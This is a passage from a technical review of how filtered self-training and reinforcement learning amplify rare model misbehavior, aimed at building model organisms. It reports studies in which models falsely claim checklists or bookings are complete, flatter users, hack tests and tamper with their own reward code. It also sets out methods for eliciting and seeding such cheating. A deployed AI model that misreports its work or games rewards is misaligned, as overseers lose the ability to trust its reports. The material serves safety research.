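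The limit can also depend on tiny differences in score. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the convergence result to users who disagree with one another and choose inconsistently. It also proves that, when all training data comes from selection, small changes to the reward can lead to very different limits. Suppose a tenth of false reports contain invented test counts, and these score slightly higher than the rest. Four rounds of ordinary best-of-16 raise their share of false reports to almost half, and a fifth removes nearly everything else. Under soft selection, with a score advantage of 0.01, they would need about 220 rounds to become as common as the other false reports.

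Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by soft selection, and retrained the generator. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to producing airplanes. Rewarding the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, also made the class proportions increasingly unequal. Airplanes were already common at the start, so the experiment confirms the direction of change but doesn't test what happens when the rewarded output starts out very rare.

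### When the harvest is small

The recursion gives probabilities, but a developer samples a finite number of responses. If one response in 10,000 contains a false report, a developer who draws 16 samples for each of 500 prompts gets 8,000 responses and should expect 0.8 false reports. There is a 45% chance of getting none.

If a round's filtered outputs contained no false reports and training imitated them perfectly, the model would never give a false report again, and no later round could bring the behavior back. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes the same loss without a filter. It shows that simple text models retrained on samples of their own output behave like the Wright–Fisher process, biologists' standard model of how gene frequencies drift in a finite population. A rare form keeps the same expected frequency from one generation to the next, but if one generation's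 sample happens to miss it, it disappears permanently.

If the researcher finds one false report among the 500 selected responses, the new rate is 0.2%. The next round should then yield about 16 false reports, with almost no chance of zero, and two more rounds bring the rate to nearly 100%. Chance therefore affects the outcome almost entirely in the first round. Under these assumptions, about 55% of researchers who ran the same experiment would report that the behavior took over, and the rest that it vanished.

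Real networks don't copy their training data exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) measured how far learners depart from pure resampling and found departures in both directions. An image autoencoder, for example, concentrated on its most common outputs and so lost variety faster. For the coding assistant, collecting no examples of the rare behavior would probably waste the round without eliminating the behavior, since 500 ordinary responses contain almost no information about something that happens once in 10,000. The researcher could then try again from roughly the same base rate.

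A single example may also be too little for a real network. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that, in an artificial environment, whether reinforcement learning picked up a new action depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with that action. The threshold was about 35. Near that threshold, learning the action was a matter of luck, so a single run could mislead in either direction. According to the paper, the number is specific to its environment and training recipe. If it did apply to the false report, getting 35 groups of 16 with at least one success each would take about 350,000 responses.

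With 10,000 prompts, the researcher expects 16 false reports and is practically certain to find some. But the model may just memorize them. If it learns the general behavior, the next round over the same prompts should yield about 250 false reports. If it only learns to give false reports on those 16 prompts, the next round yields about 32, of which 16 are memorized and 16 occur by chance. In that case, 10,000 new prompts would still yield only 16. Sampling from prompts the model hasn't trained on is therefore the better way to tell whether the behavior is spreading.

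Collecting only a few examples in the first round also limits which versions of the behavior survive. A random set of 16 false reports has a 19% chance of containing none with invented test counts. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* describes a similar loss of rare capabilities when each model descends from a single parent model, and proposes merging models with complementary abilities or returning to real data.

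### When training falls short of the harvest

Perfect imitation is a strong assumption even when there are many filtered outputs to train on. Suppose each round of best-of-16 multiplies the odds of a false report by only 4. Four rounds then bring the rate to 2.5% instead of 99.9%, and reaching one half takes about seven. The odds still grow exponentially, but small shortfalls in each round compound.

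This is also why repetition helps with rejection sampling in practice. Suppose the researcher draws 160,000 responses per round. The first round yields 16 false reports, and training on them raises the rate tenfold, to 0.1%. The second round yields 160 examples and, after another tenfold increase, the third yields 1,600. The three rounds use 480,000 responses, whereas collecting 1,600 examples from the base model would take 16 million.

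Nothing guarantees a tenfold increase. The extra rounds in Chaudhry's puzzle experiment added little, although a model that imitated perfectly would have solved every training problem in the set after the first round. This suggests that real training can fall far short of perfect imitation, at least with a small set of prompts.

Restarting from the base model each round, as Zelikman et al. and Singh et al. do, would make no difference if imitation were perfect. When training is imperfect, a restarted model has to relearn the whole change from the base model each round. *Echo Chamber* (2025) tried restarting with 150-million-parameter models, drawing 64 solutions per math problem and training on the distinct correct ones. Over three rounds, the models shifted toward a single dominant answer format more slowly than under PPO, and they also scored lower. The paper suggests that the repeated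 restarts caused the slower shift and might help preserve variety. The slower shift would be a drawback for someone trying to amplify a rare behavior.

### Mixing in reference data

Developers can add unfiltered data to each round, either samples from the base model or the data that it originally trained on. Let a be the share of training examples that come from selection, and let the rest come from the base model. If training is perfect, the false-report rate changes from p to

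new rate = (1 − a) · ε + a · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

While p is small, the last term is about a · n · p. The product a · n therefore decides what happens. If it is below 1, each round's contribution shrinks, and the rate settles near ε · (1 − a)/(1 − a · n). If it is above 1, the behavior grows until batches often contain several false reports, at which point selecting one of them no longer multiplies the rate by n. For n = 16 and ε = 0.0001:

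| Share of selected data, a | a · n | Long-run rate of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05% |
| 0.0625 | 1 | 0.36% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 50% |

Doubling the selected share, a, from 5% to 10% makes the final rate more than 100 times as high. Above the threshold, the base rate hardly affects the final rate. A behavior that started at one in a million would still reach 6.7% at a = 0.1, but would stay below one in 200,000 at a = 0.05. Growth is slow near the threshold, so at a = 0.1 the rate is only about 2% after ten rounds.

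Reference data also limits how common the behavior can become. Even if every selected response contained a false report, the rate could hardly exceed a, the selected responses' share of the training data. Under rejection sampling, every selected response does contain one, so the model reaches that limit in the first round. A developer who assumes that a 5% share is too small to matter would be right about best-of-16, but rejection sampling would bring the rate to 5%.

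### What the theory of reference data guarantees

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays close to the base distribution when a · n is below 1. Suppose no response is yet more than C times as likely as under the base model. Selection multiplies its probability by at most n, and only in a share a of the data, so after another round the ratio is at most (1 − a) + a · n · C. This doesn't exceed C if

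C = (1 − a)/(1 − a · n)

The KL divergence from the base model therefore cannot exceed ln C. For n = 16 and a = 0.05, C is 4.75 and the limit is 1.56 nats. The false report becomes about 4.7 times as common, so a rare behavior gets almost the full increase the bound allows.

The expected value of exp(reward) also provably remains above its starting level, so reference data doesn't cancel the selection entirely. This second guarantee is very weak for rare behaviors. With soft selection at the same n and a, it ensures only that the false-report rate is at least 0.0103%, barely above the original 0.01%.

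These results bound the distance but don't show that the process converges. Zhao and colleagues prove that, below the same threshold, the model converges to a single distribution regardless of where it started, and the remaining distance is multiplied by at most a · n each round. They leave open whether the process converges when the selected share is larger. For best-of-n with a yes-or-no filter, it converges for any a below 1. The new rate is an increasing, concave function of the old rate and equals it at exactly one point, so the rate moves steadily toward that point.

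*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the reward is fixed. In its model, users' tastes drift toward whatever the generator produces. If all the training data comes from selection, an early advantage can become permanent. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where users began with a clear preference for airplanes, the share of airplanes among generated images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a clear preference for cats, cats became dominant instead.

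Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and the users' tastes converge to a single equilibrium regardless of where they start. Their condition for this depends on how sharply users choose and holds for any number of samples n, whereas the condition a · n < 1 fails for every fixed a once n is large enough. But their condition is so strict that, at the sharpness used in the experiments, it allows a selected share of only about one part in ten billion.

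In the experiment that illustrates the theorem, selected images made up 10% of the training data. Class proportions stayed close to uniform for 20 rounds, whichever class the users preferred at first. The reference images were also uniform, which weakens this evidence. Even if every selected image had shown an airplane, airplanes would have made up only 19% of the training data.

The same settings would be much less reassuring for a rare behavior. Their soft selection can multiply the odds of a favored output by about 148 in one round, and a tenth of that is still far above 1. If users kept a fixed preference for an output that started at 1 in 10,000, the formula that Wei and colleagues derive for unlimited n would put its long-run share at 9.4%. The general rule is to multiply the selected share by the factor by which selection amplifies a rare behavior. That factor is n for best-of-n, and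 the exponential of the reward advantage for soft selection with many samples.

The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four classes above 8% while users initially favored airplanes. When half the data came from a uniform reference set, all four classes fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. A reference set designed to favor those classes kept them between 8.4% and 11.3%, though it made up only a third of the data. A developer who wanted to suppress false reports could use honest reports as the reference data instead of a random sample of the base model's outputs.

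### A KL penalty pulls back differently

Mixing data and penalizing KL divergence both keep a model near its starting point, but they treat rare behaviors differently. Training on an equal mixture of selected and base-model responses averages the two distributions. A KL penalty with the model as the first argument instead leads to their geometric average. This multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales, so anything improbable under either distribution stays improbable.

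Yang and colleagues show that, for suitable weights, repeated best-of-n with geometric averaging converges to an equilibrium of a game in which each player tries to match or beat the other's score and is penalized for moving away from the base model. This result covers equal weights on the best-of-n policy and the base model. With those weights and n = 16, the rate of the false report settles at 0.16%, compared with 50% for the half-and-half data mixture. The order of the two arguments in the KL divergence makes little difference to the first training step, but here it changes the final rate by a factor of about 300.

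The result also depends on how the algorithm scales its rewards. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives a similar recursion for GRPO with a KL penalty toward the base model:

new odds = base odds · exp(1/(β · √(p(1 − p) + c)))

Here p is the previous pass rate and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each iteration starts again from the base model's odds and depends on the previous policy only through its pass rate. Mroueh proves that the pass rate at the fixed point is always higher than the base model's.

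Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it gives a rare success a very large weight. At β = 1 and with a very small c, the formula raises the probability of the false report from 0.01% to nearly 100% in one iteration, while the KL-regularized solution with the unscaled reward stops at 0.027%. The formula assumes that the pass rate is known exactly and the exact optimum is reached. In practice, almost every group of 16 responses would contain no false report, so finite sampling is as much of an obstacle for GRPO as for filtered self-training.

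## Experiments in harvesting misbehavior a model almost never shows

A researcher rarely knows in advance how often a model will misbehave, and may sample thousands of responses without finding one to train on. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues ran into this problem in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), when they tried to train gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on its own reward hacking. Their experiment is old for this field, but it is probably still the most direct test of filtered self-training on a rare misbehavior.

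### Five tasks that reward only cheating

McKee-Reid and colleagues adapted a series of five tasks from work by Denison and colleagues. The misbehavior being tested becomes steadily more serious across the tasks, from agreeing with a user's opinions to rewriting the code that computes the model's reward.

| Task | What the model must do to pass | Output-token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | Answer a question in line with the user's stated views, with a score of at least 0.9 from a grader model | 100,000 |
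| Tool-use flattery | Rate deliberately poor poems at least 3 out of 5 | 500,000 |
| Nudged rubric modification | Report a checklist as complete when it isn't, despite a note in the file that the user will double-check | 1,500,000 |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | Make the same false report, without the note in the file | 100,000 |
| Reward tampering | Change its own reward function so that it returns a positive value | None (test only) |

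The two checklist tasks closely resemble the coding assistant's false report. In both, the user is about to rely on a list of checks for an expensive training run, and the model has not done its assigned checks. An honest answer fails the filter, so every response that passes is an example of reward hacking.

The researchers took one task at a time and did a single round on each. In each round, they sampled attempts from the latest model, kept every attempt that reached the threshold, and fine-tuned the model on those. If fewer than 10 attempts reached the threshold, they stopped there. They ran the whole series three times with each of two sampling methods.

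With plain sampling, the model had one attempt at the task. With reflection, it saw its reward after a failed attempt, wrote down how it might do better, and tried again in the same context, up to five times in all. Both methods had the same budget of output tokens for each task. The budget excluded input tokens, which providers can often process cheaply by caching them, so reflection's longer contexts did not count toward the budget.

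### What reflection found without training

Before any fine-tuning, gpt-4o-mini never passed either checklist task or the reward-tampering task in 10,240 independent attempts at each. These results are compatible with any base rate from zero to about 0.03%. For example, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would be absent from 10,240 attempts 36% of the time. The difference between zero and a rate this low hardly matters for collecting training data, because independent sampling would yield few or no examples.

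When McKee-Reid and colleagues let the same model reflect, it made the false report on the insubordinate task in 2% of 512 sessions, each a sequence of several attempts and reflections. This rate is per session, so it is not directly comparable to the per-attempt rate in the plain trials. But even with ten attempts per session, it would be about 0.2% of attempts, several times the highest rate consistent with the plain trials.

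More capable models needed less help to make the false report. The larger gpt-4o made it in 0.2% of single attempts, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, made it in about 1%. With reflection, the rate reached 97% for the most susceptible model. Reflection alone never produced reward tampering in gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini, the two models tested for it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that played a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. Many agents needed several games, with wins and losses, before they first exploited a planted loophole, and after that they almost always exploited it again. The weights didn't change, as in the sessions with reflection, so a model's behavior on a single attempt can be a poor guide to its behavior after some experience.

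Starting rates also vary widely among newer models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates near zero for models such as the Claude 4.5 series and GPT-4o, but about 12% to 16% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning. A researcher could collect examples from R1-Zero without any special method.

### How many examples each method collected

The table gives the number of passing attempts in each run. A dash means that the run had already stopped.

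| Task | Plain, run 1 | Plain, run 2 | Plain, run 3 | Reflection, run 1 | Reflection, run 2 | Reflection, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 336 | 310 | 282 | 91 | 81 | 71 |
| Tool-use flattery | 20 | 10 | 59 | 70 | 56 | 35 |
| Nudged rubric | under 10 | under 10 | 19 | 12 | 45 | 5 |
| Insubordinate rubric | – | – | 342 | 78 | 144 | – |

On the sycophancy task, where passing was common, reflection collected fewer than a third as many examples as the plain runs, because it used part of the token budget on failed attempts and on reflecting on them. It helped more on the later tasks. On the nudged checklist, two of the three plain runs and one of the three runs with reflection stopped for lack of material, despite this task having by far the largest budget. A difference of one run in three could easily be chance. The comparison before training is better evidence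 for reflection because it includes thousands of attempts.

In the third plain run, the behavior spread quickly once there were examples to select. The model needed up to 1.5 million output tokens to produce 19 false reports on the nudged task, or about one per 79,000 tokens. After fine-tuning on them, it produced 342 on the insubordinate task within 100,000 tokens, or one per 292, a roughly 270-fold increase. Each attempt requires the model to find a file, read it and write an answer, so at that rate a large share of attempts probably passed. The untrained model had never passed either task.

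This comes close to what a perfect round of rejection sampling would do, but the test was easy. Each checklist task used a single prompt, and the two tasks differed only in how the checklist file looked. The model had learned to repeat a false report in almost the same situation, so the jump is little evidence of whether it would make one elsewhere.

The same figures give a rough limit on how rare a behavior can be before this procedure fails. If attempts at the nudged task also averaged about 300 tokens, the budget allowed about 5,000 attempts, and collecting 10 examples required a pass rate of about 0.2%. A behavior with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would have yielded an average of one example every two runs. The earlier tasks presumably raised the pass rate on later ones, but in most of the plain runs they did not raise it enough.

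After training, the researchers tested the models on 1,024 single attempts per task, without reflection. In two of the three reflection runs, the model tampered with its reward in very rare cases, although it had never trained on the reward-tampering task. This never happened in the plain runs, but only one of them completed the series, so there was little opportunity to see tampering after comparable training.

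McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that their budget was small, that they trained only one model, and that results vary widely between runs because each involves random sampling followed by four rounds of fine-tuning. They used the default training settings because searching for better ones was too expensive. They also point out that in realistic training, reward hacking would make up only a small part of the passing responses. An earlier version of the curriculum by Denison and colleagues partly addressed this problem and gave similar results.

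A filter that looks only at the final report also keeps attempts that were not deliberate deception. In one transcript the model planned to mislead the user and then did so, but in many others it tried to complete the missing checklist items, even though the prompt said it was too late.

### What enters the training data

A researcher who changes the context to make a rare behavior more common can train the model on a different prompt from the one used for sampling. McKee-Reid and colleagues added only the successful attempt to the training set, leaving out the failed attempts and reflections that helped produce it. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to do on the first try what it had previously done only after failing.

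Keeping the whole session would instead teach the model to fail, look at the reward, and then cheat. That might suit a researcher studying agents that learn from feedback during a task, but it would be a poor way to build a coding assistant that gives false reports unprompted.

Dropping the reflections can move the training target further from the base model than plain filtering would. The successful attempts are sampled after the model has reflected, so they may favor different kinds of false report from those it would give without reflecting. A researcher who wants examples close to the model's natural behavior should therefore use the mildest change of context that produces enough of them. Asking a model to reflect on a low score is fairly mild, since it doesn't tell the model to cheat.

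Sampled text can also retain traces of the context that produced it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gpt-4o-mini solved programming problems that each came with one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, and the model wrote special code for particular tests in 28% of its responses. The experimenters drew 10 responses per problem, kept only the 146 honest solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt.

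The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the training data kept the original system prompt, cheating fell. The increase probably came from the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on the answers alone would test this explanation, but the post doesn't report that experiment. Similar data also made GPT-4o cheat more, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on hidden quirks that a model passes on to copies of itself.

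For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, the same training reduced cheating, though by less than training with the original prompt did. Whether the training raises or lowers cheating therefore depends partly on how often the model cheated beforehand. Keeping cheating responses instead of honest ones and removing the system prompt produced the most cheating. The post recommends this combination for building model organisms, although it loses some of the naturalness that makes filtering attractive.

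### Hints, documents and borrowed examples

Researchers who use reinforcement learning also have to elicit a rare behavior before they can reinforce it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) compares two ways to do this with four open models. The coding tasks had loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. In one setting, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt but told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most of the KL penalties tested.

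In the other setting, the researchers left the hints out of the prompt and instead fine-tuned the models beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic articles, blog posts and papers describing the loopholes. Both Olmo models then learned to exploit the loopholes during RL, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers combined the documents with the hints, all four models learned to cheat. OpenAI had already fully trained the GPT-OSS models before the researchers fine-tuned them on the documents, while the Olmo models had not yet been through the usual later stages of training. The difference in results may therefore reflect either the model family or its earlier training.

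The models learned about the loopholes from the documents, but this mostly did not make them cheat more before RL began unless the prompt mildly encouraged cheating. The Olmo results therefore suggest that an evaluation can miss a behavior that occurs often enough for RL to reinforce. A single round of filtering on a small number of samples might have found no examples of it.

Another solution is to take the first examples from a different model. *Aviary* (2024) describes training agents on scientific tasks so hard that expert iteration rejected most attempts and the agents learned very slowly. The developers first trained each agent on 2,841 successful attempts by a larger model, then switched to the agent's own successes once it could solve a reasonable share of the problems. Most of the improvement came from the larger model's examples.

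*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few examples of cheating from another model can lead a model to learn cheating during RL. The models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but they could also edit the program that checked the answer. Under RL alone, six of eight models never learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not learned to cheat on 15,599 passing solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 190 (1.2%) were cheats. These models still almost never cheated at the start of RL, but several began to within 100 steps. Two, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, eventually cheated in over 96% of test responses, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning.

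The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the large dataset, but about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) showed cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share while holding dataset size fixed, and found that cheating appeared sooner with larger shares. This favors rejection sampling over best-of-n for a rare behavior.

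Examples borrowed from another model also determine which form of cheating a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, nearly always overrode the checking function, while Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered cheating through RL alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. Researchers who want to know how a model would misbehave by itself should avoid seeding it with another model's methods.

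### Measured growth from a low starting point

Few studies follow a rare misbehavior through successive rounds of filtered self-training and report its rate after each round. Others start with a misbehavior that is already common. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for example, the model cheated about 76% of the time before it generated any of its own training data. Most measurements of a misbehavior growing from near zero come from reinforcement learning or from a single round of selection.

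El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide the clearest single-round figures. They had 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, two versions for each of 1,024 prompts. A simulated audience of 20 people chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the winners. This is best-of-2 with popularity as the filter, and nothing in it selected for dishonesty directly. GPT-4o then judged outputs on new prompts:

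| Behavior | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 6.97% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.60% → 1.69% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 3.97% | 7.78% → 6.64% |

Best-of-2 can at most double the rate of a behavior among the selected responses, and most of these changes are much smaller, as expected if audiences only slightly preferred the dishonest versions. Disinformation from Qwen on social media rose by a factor of 2.4, more than selection alone allows. But the final rate corresponds to about 41 posts on 1,024 prompts, and exactly doubling would give 34, so chance could explain the difference. The fall for Llama shows that a popular style can also displace a misbehavior.

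Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced much larger changes through repeated selection in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained Llama model that almost never misbehaved. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment with simulated users, and training reinforced the top sixteenth by user satisfaction and discouraged the bottom sixteenth. In one environment, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which is nearly identical to the coding assistant's false report.

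Batches this small would almost never contain a behavior with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, but satisfaction scores also vary among responses that fall short of an outright lie. An evasive answer about the error might please the user more than a frank one, and selecting for evasion could make a false claim more likely in the next round. Williams and colleagues likewise suggest that their method picks up subtle differences among initially harmless responses. Filtering by score may therefore produce a behavior that the base model almost never shows, as long as the steps toward it also score well.

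Their first version used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on only the top conversations. It gave similar results but seemed to improve more slowly and less reliably, so they switched to the method that also learns from failures. They did not publish a controlled comparison, but this is one of the few direct reports of expert iteration on this kind of misbehavior.

A higher starting rate of cheating does not always lead to faster growth. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tracked 325 RL runs on coding problems with two loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and recorded when at least half of the sampled responses cheated. Some models that cheated more at the start took substantially longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with the same settings also differed. Drawing more responses per prompt made models reach that point sooner, as did ordering the problems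 from easy to hard.

This is evidence against predicting growth from the average base rate alone, as the ideal recursion for repeated selection does. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the chances of correct, cheating and other responses separately for each prompt. It multiplies existing tendencies and also lets an outcome on one prompt change behavior on others, including prompts where the model has not yet cheated. They fitted it to 10 runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger one. Its typical error in predicting the median time for the cheating rate to reach 50% was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also searched over orderings of the same problems and found some that let the model train nearly twice as long before cheating took over.

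### When honest work also passes

All of these results depend on the filter favoring the misbehavior at least slightly. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested selection without training, on tasks that an agent can also pass honestly. At each turn, a second model chose the most promising of several proposed actions. A judge found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, and no setting differed significantly from its baseline. On one task, however, the second model chose the shortcut.

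Those 17 attempts are 0.7% of the total. If a developer trained a model on all 2,300, the share of cheating examples would be a little over half of what was enough to prime several of Khalifa and colleagues' models.

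## What happens to the model's other skills and its variety

Training the coding assistant to make false reports more often also slightly changes how it answers chemistry questions, because a neural network computes every answer with the same parameters. Ideally, only the frequency of false reports would change. Conditioning on the filter keeps the different kinds of false report in their original proportions, and it leaves the answers to other prompts alone because the model defines a separate distribution for each prompt. A lookup table with one entry per prompt would behave this way.

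Losing old skills during new training is called catastrophic forgetting. It is a problem for people who make model organisms, because a detector that distinguishes the organism from the original model may only be detecting general damage.

A guarantee against forgetting has to depend on how much the model changes on prompts unrelated to the new task. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a set of such prompts can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL(model‖base)), measured on those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats on each prompt allows a change of up to 20 percentage points, and 0.5 nats allows any change. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound and notes that a penalty applied on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the new data resemble the old. Keeping the assistant close to the base model on coding tasks therefore doesn't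 guarantee that it will keep its chemistry skills. But developers can't measure divergence on everything a model knows, so it would be very useful to predict forgetting from the new task alone.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for such a predictor. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on math problems, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained models under many settings, some with GRPO and no KL penalty, others with SFT. To measure the effect on old skills, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. As the new skill improved, the old ones barely changed under GRPO but declined under SFT, most sharply after training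 on math.

The SFT examples for math and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and were filtered for correct final answers. This part of the study therefore compares RL with training on other models' outputs, not with filtered self-training.

To test possible predictors of forgetting, the researchers built a toy task on which they could train a small network to convergence many times. The network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so "4" is a correct answer to a picture of an 8. The researchers first trained the network on this task together with recognizing items of clothing, then trained it on digits alone and tracked its accuracy on clothing. The KL divergence from the base network to the trained one, measured on the digits, accounted for almost all the variation in forgetting, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). The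 size of the change in the weights was a much weaker predictor, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71.

The best predictor of forgetting is KL(base‖model), which the ln n bound does not limit. But the reverse direction, KL(model‖base), predicted forgetting nearly as well in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93, so the direction may matter less for prediction than for the bounds.

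A formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits the divergence into parts. If training raises the pass rate from ε to q, then

KL(base‖model) = ε ln(ε/q) + (1 − ε) ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − q)] + ε · D_pass + (1 − ε) · D_fail

D_pass and D_fail are the divergences within the passing and failing responses, and both are zero if training preserves the proportions in each group. The first two terms depend only on the pass rates, so they are the same for every method that reaches a given q. For the false report, they total 0.69 nats if training raises its rate to 50% and 4.60 nats if it raises it to 99%. For a behavior that starts at 50%, reaching 99% takes only 1.61 nats. By this measure, making a rare behavior nearly universal puts other skills at more risk than doing the same with a common one.

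### Samples from the current model

Shenfeld and colleagues then asked which feature of RL protects old skills. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods that differ in whether the model trains on its own current responses and whether it also learns from wrong answers. Training only on correct answers from the current model caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that used both correct and incorrect examples caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore doesn't explain the protection, but sampling from the current model might. Because the offline examples came from other models, this comparison can't separate the effect of using another model's answers from the effect of using answers from an earlier version of the same model.

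In the toy task, the researchers could calculate the labels that give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence. By their projection lemma, these labels follow the base network's own distribution conditioned on a correct answer, which is the target of rejection sampling. SFT on these labels preserved the old skill better than RL did. Filtered self-training can apparently retain skills very well when the network gets close to this target, but whether language models get that close was an open question.

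Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Retaining by Doing* by comparing training on a model's own responses with training on another model's. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge questions, or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. The first method sampled five responses per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on them for two epochs (passes over the data). The second fine-tuned on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the third was GRPO. The table gives the average drop on the other tests in percentage points, with KL(base‖model) in parentheses.

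| Model and new task | Own responses, sampled once | Larger model's responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
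| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Training a model on its own responses did not protect its other skills. In three of the six rows, it did more damage than training on the larger model's responses. Two of the tests measured safety, so a model organism built from a single round of filtered outputs could lose safety training unrelated to the flaw its makers wanted.

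Fresh sampling made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues drew new responses at the start of each epoch, fine-tuning was about as accurate on the new task as training on the larger model's data, or more accurate, and caused mild or no forgetting. They evidently didn't need to sample at every gradient step, as RL does. They tested Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on instruction following and knowledge questions.

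They also ran REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, which amounts to fine-tuning on the current model's correct responses at each step. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost almost none of their other skills after training on knowledge questions or Countdown. After instruction training, Qwen lost 2.9 points and Llama 7.7, compared with 0.2 and 3.4 under GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on instruction following. In both studies, fresh correct responses provided most of the protection, even without incorrect responses to learn from.

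### Why old or foreign data might do more harm

Chen and colleagues use a simulation, which Lambert also presents in his textbook, to offer an explanation of why RL can forget less than SFT. The policy consists of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and training has to move the second curve to a distant target. SFT, which puts the target first in the KL divergence, pulled probability away from the old curve and reduced that curve's overlap with its original form by 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL, which puts the policy first, mostly moved the second curve and left the old one intact. When the policy had only one curve, SFT forgot slightly less than RL. With two curves and a more distant target, RL began to forget too.

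The simulated SFT data came from a region to which the policy assigned very little probability. The simulation therefore represents training on another model's text fairly well, but it represents filtered self-training less well, because there the model generated the examples itself.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks at individual tokens instead. In outside data, it found a large cluster of tokens to which the model gave a low probability while giving a different token a high one. The model's own responses lacked this cluster. Leaving out tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and uncertainty nearly eliminated forgetting. This helps explain why training on outside data can be harmful, but not why Chen and colleagues saw such large losses from a model's own responses.

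Filtering for a rare behavior could bring back tokens that conflict with the model's confident predictions. Suppose a false report begins with a token that has a probability of 0.0001, at a point where the model is almost certain to write something else. Every false report kept for training then contains one of these conflicts, even though the model wrote it. If the low rate instead comes from four successive choices with a probability of 0.1 each, the conflict at any one token is much milder. Two behaviors with the same base rate could therefore cause different amounts of forgetting.

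### Does KL divergence always predict the loss?

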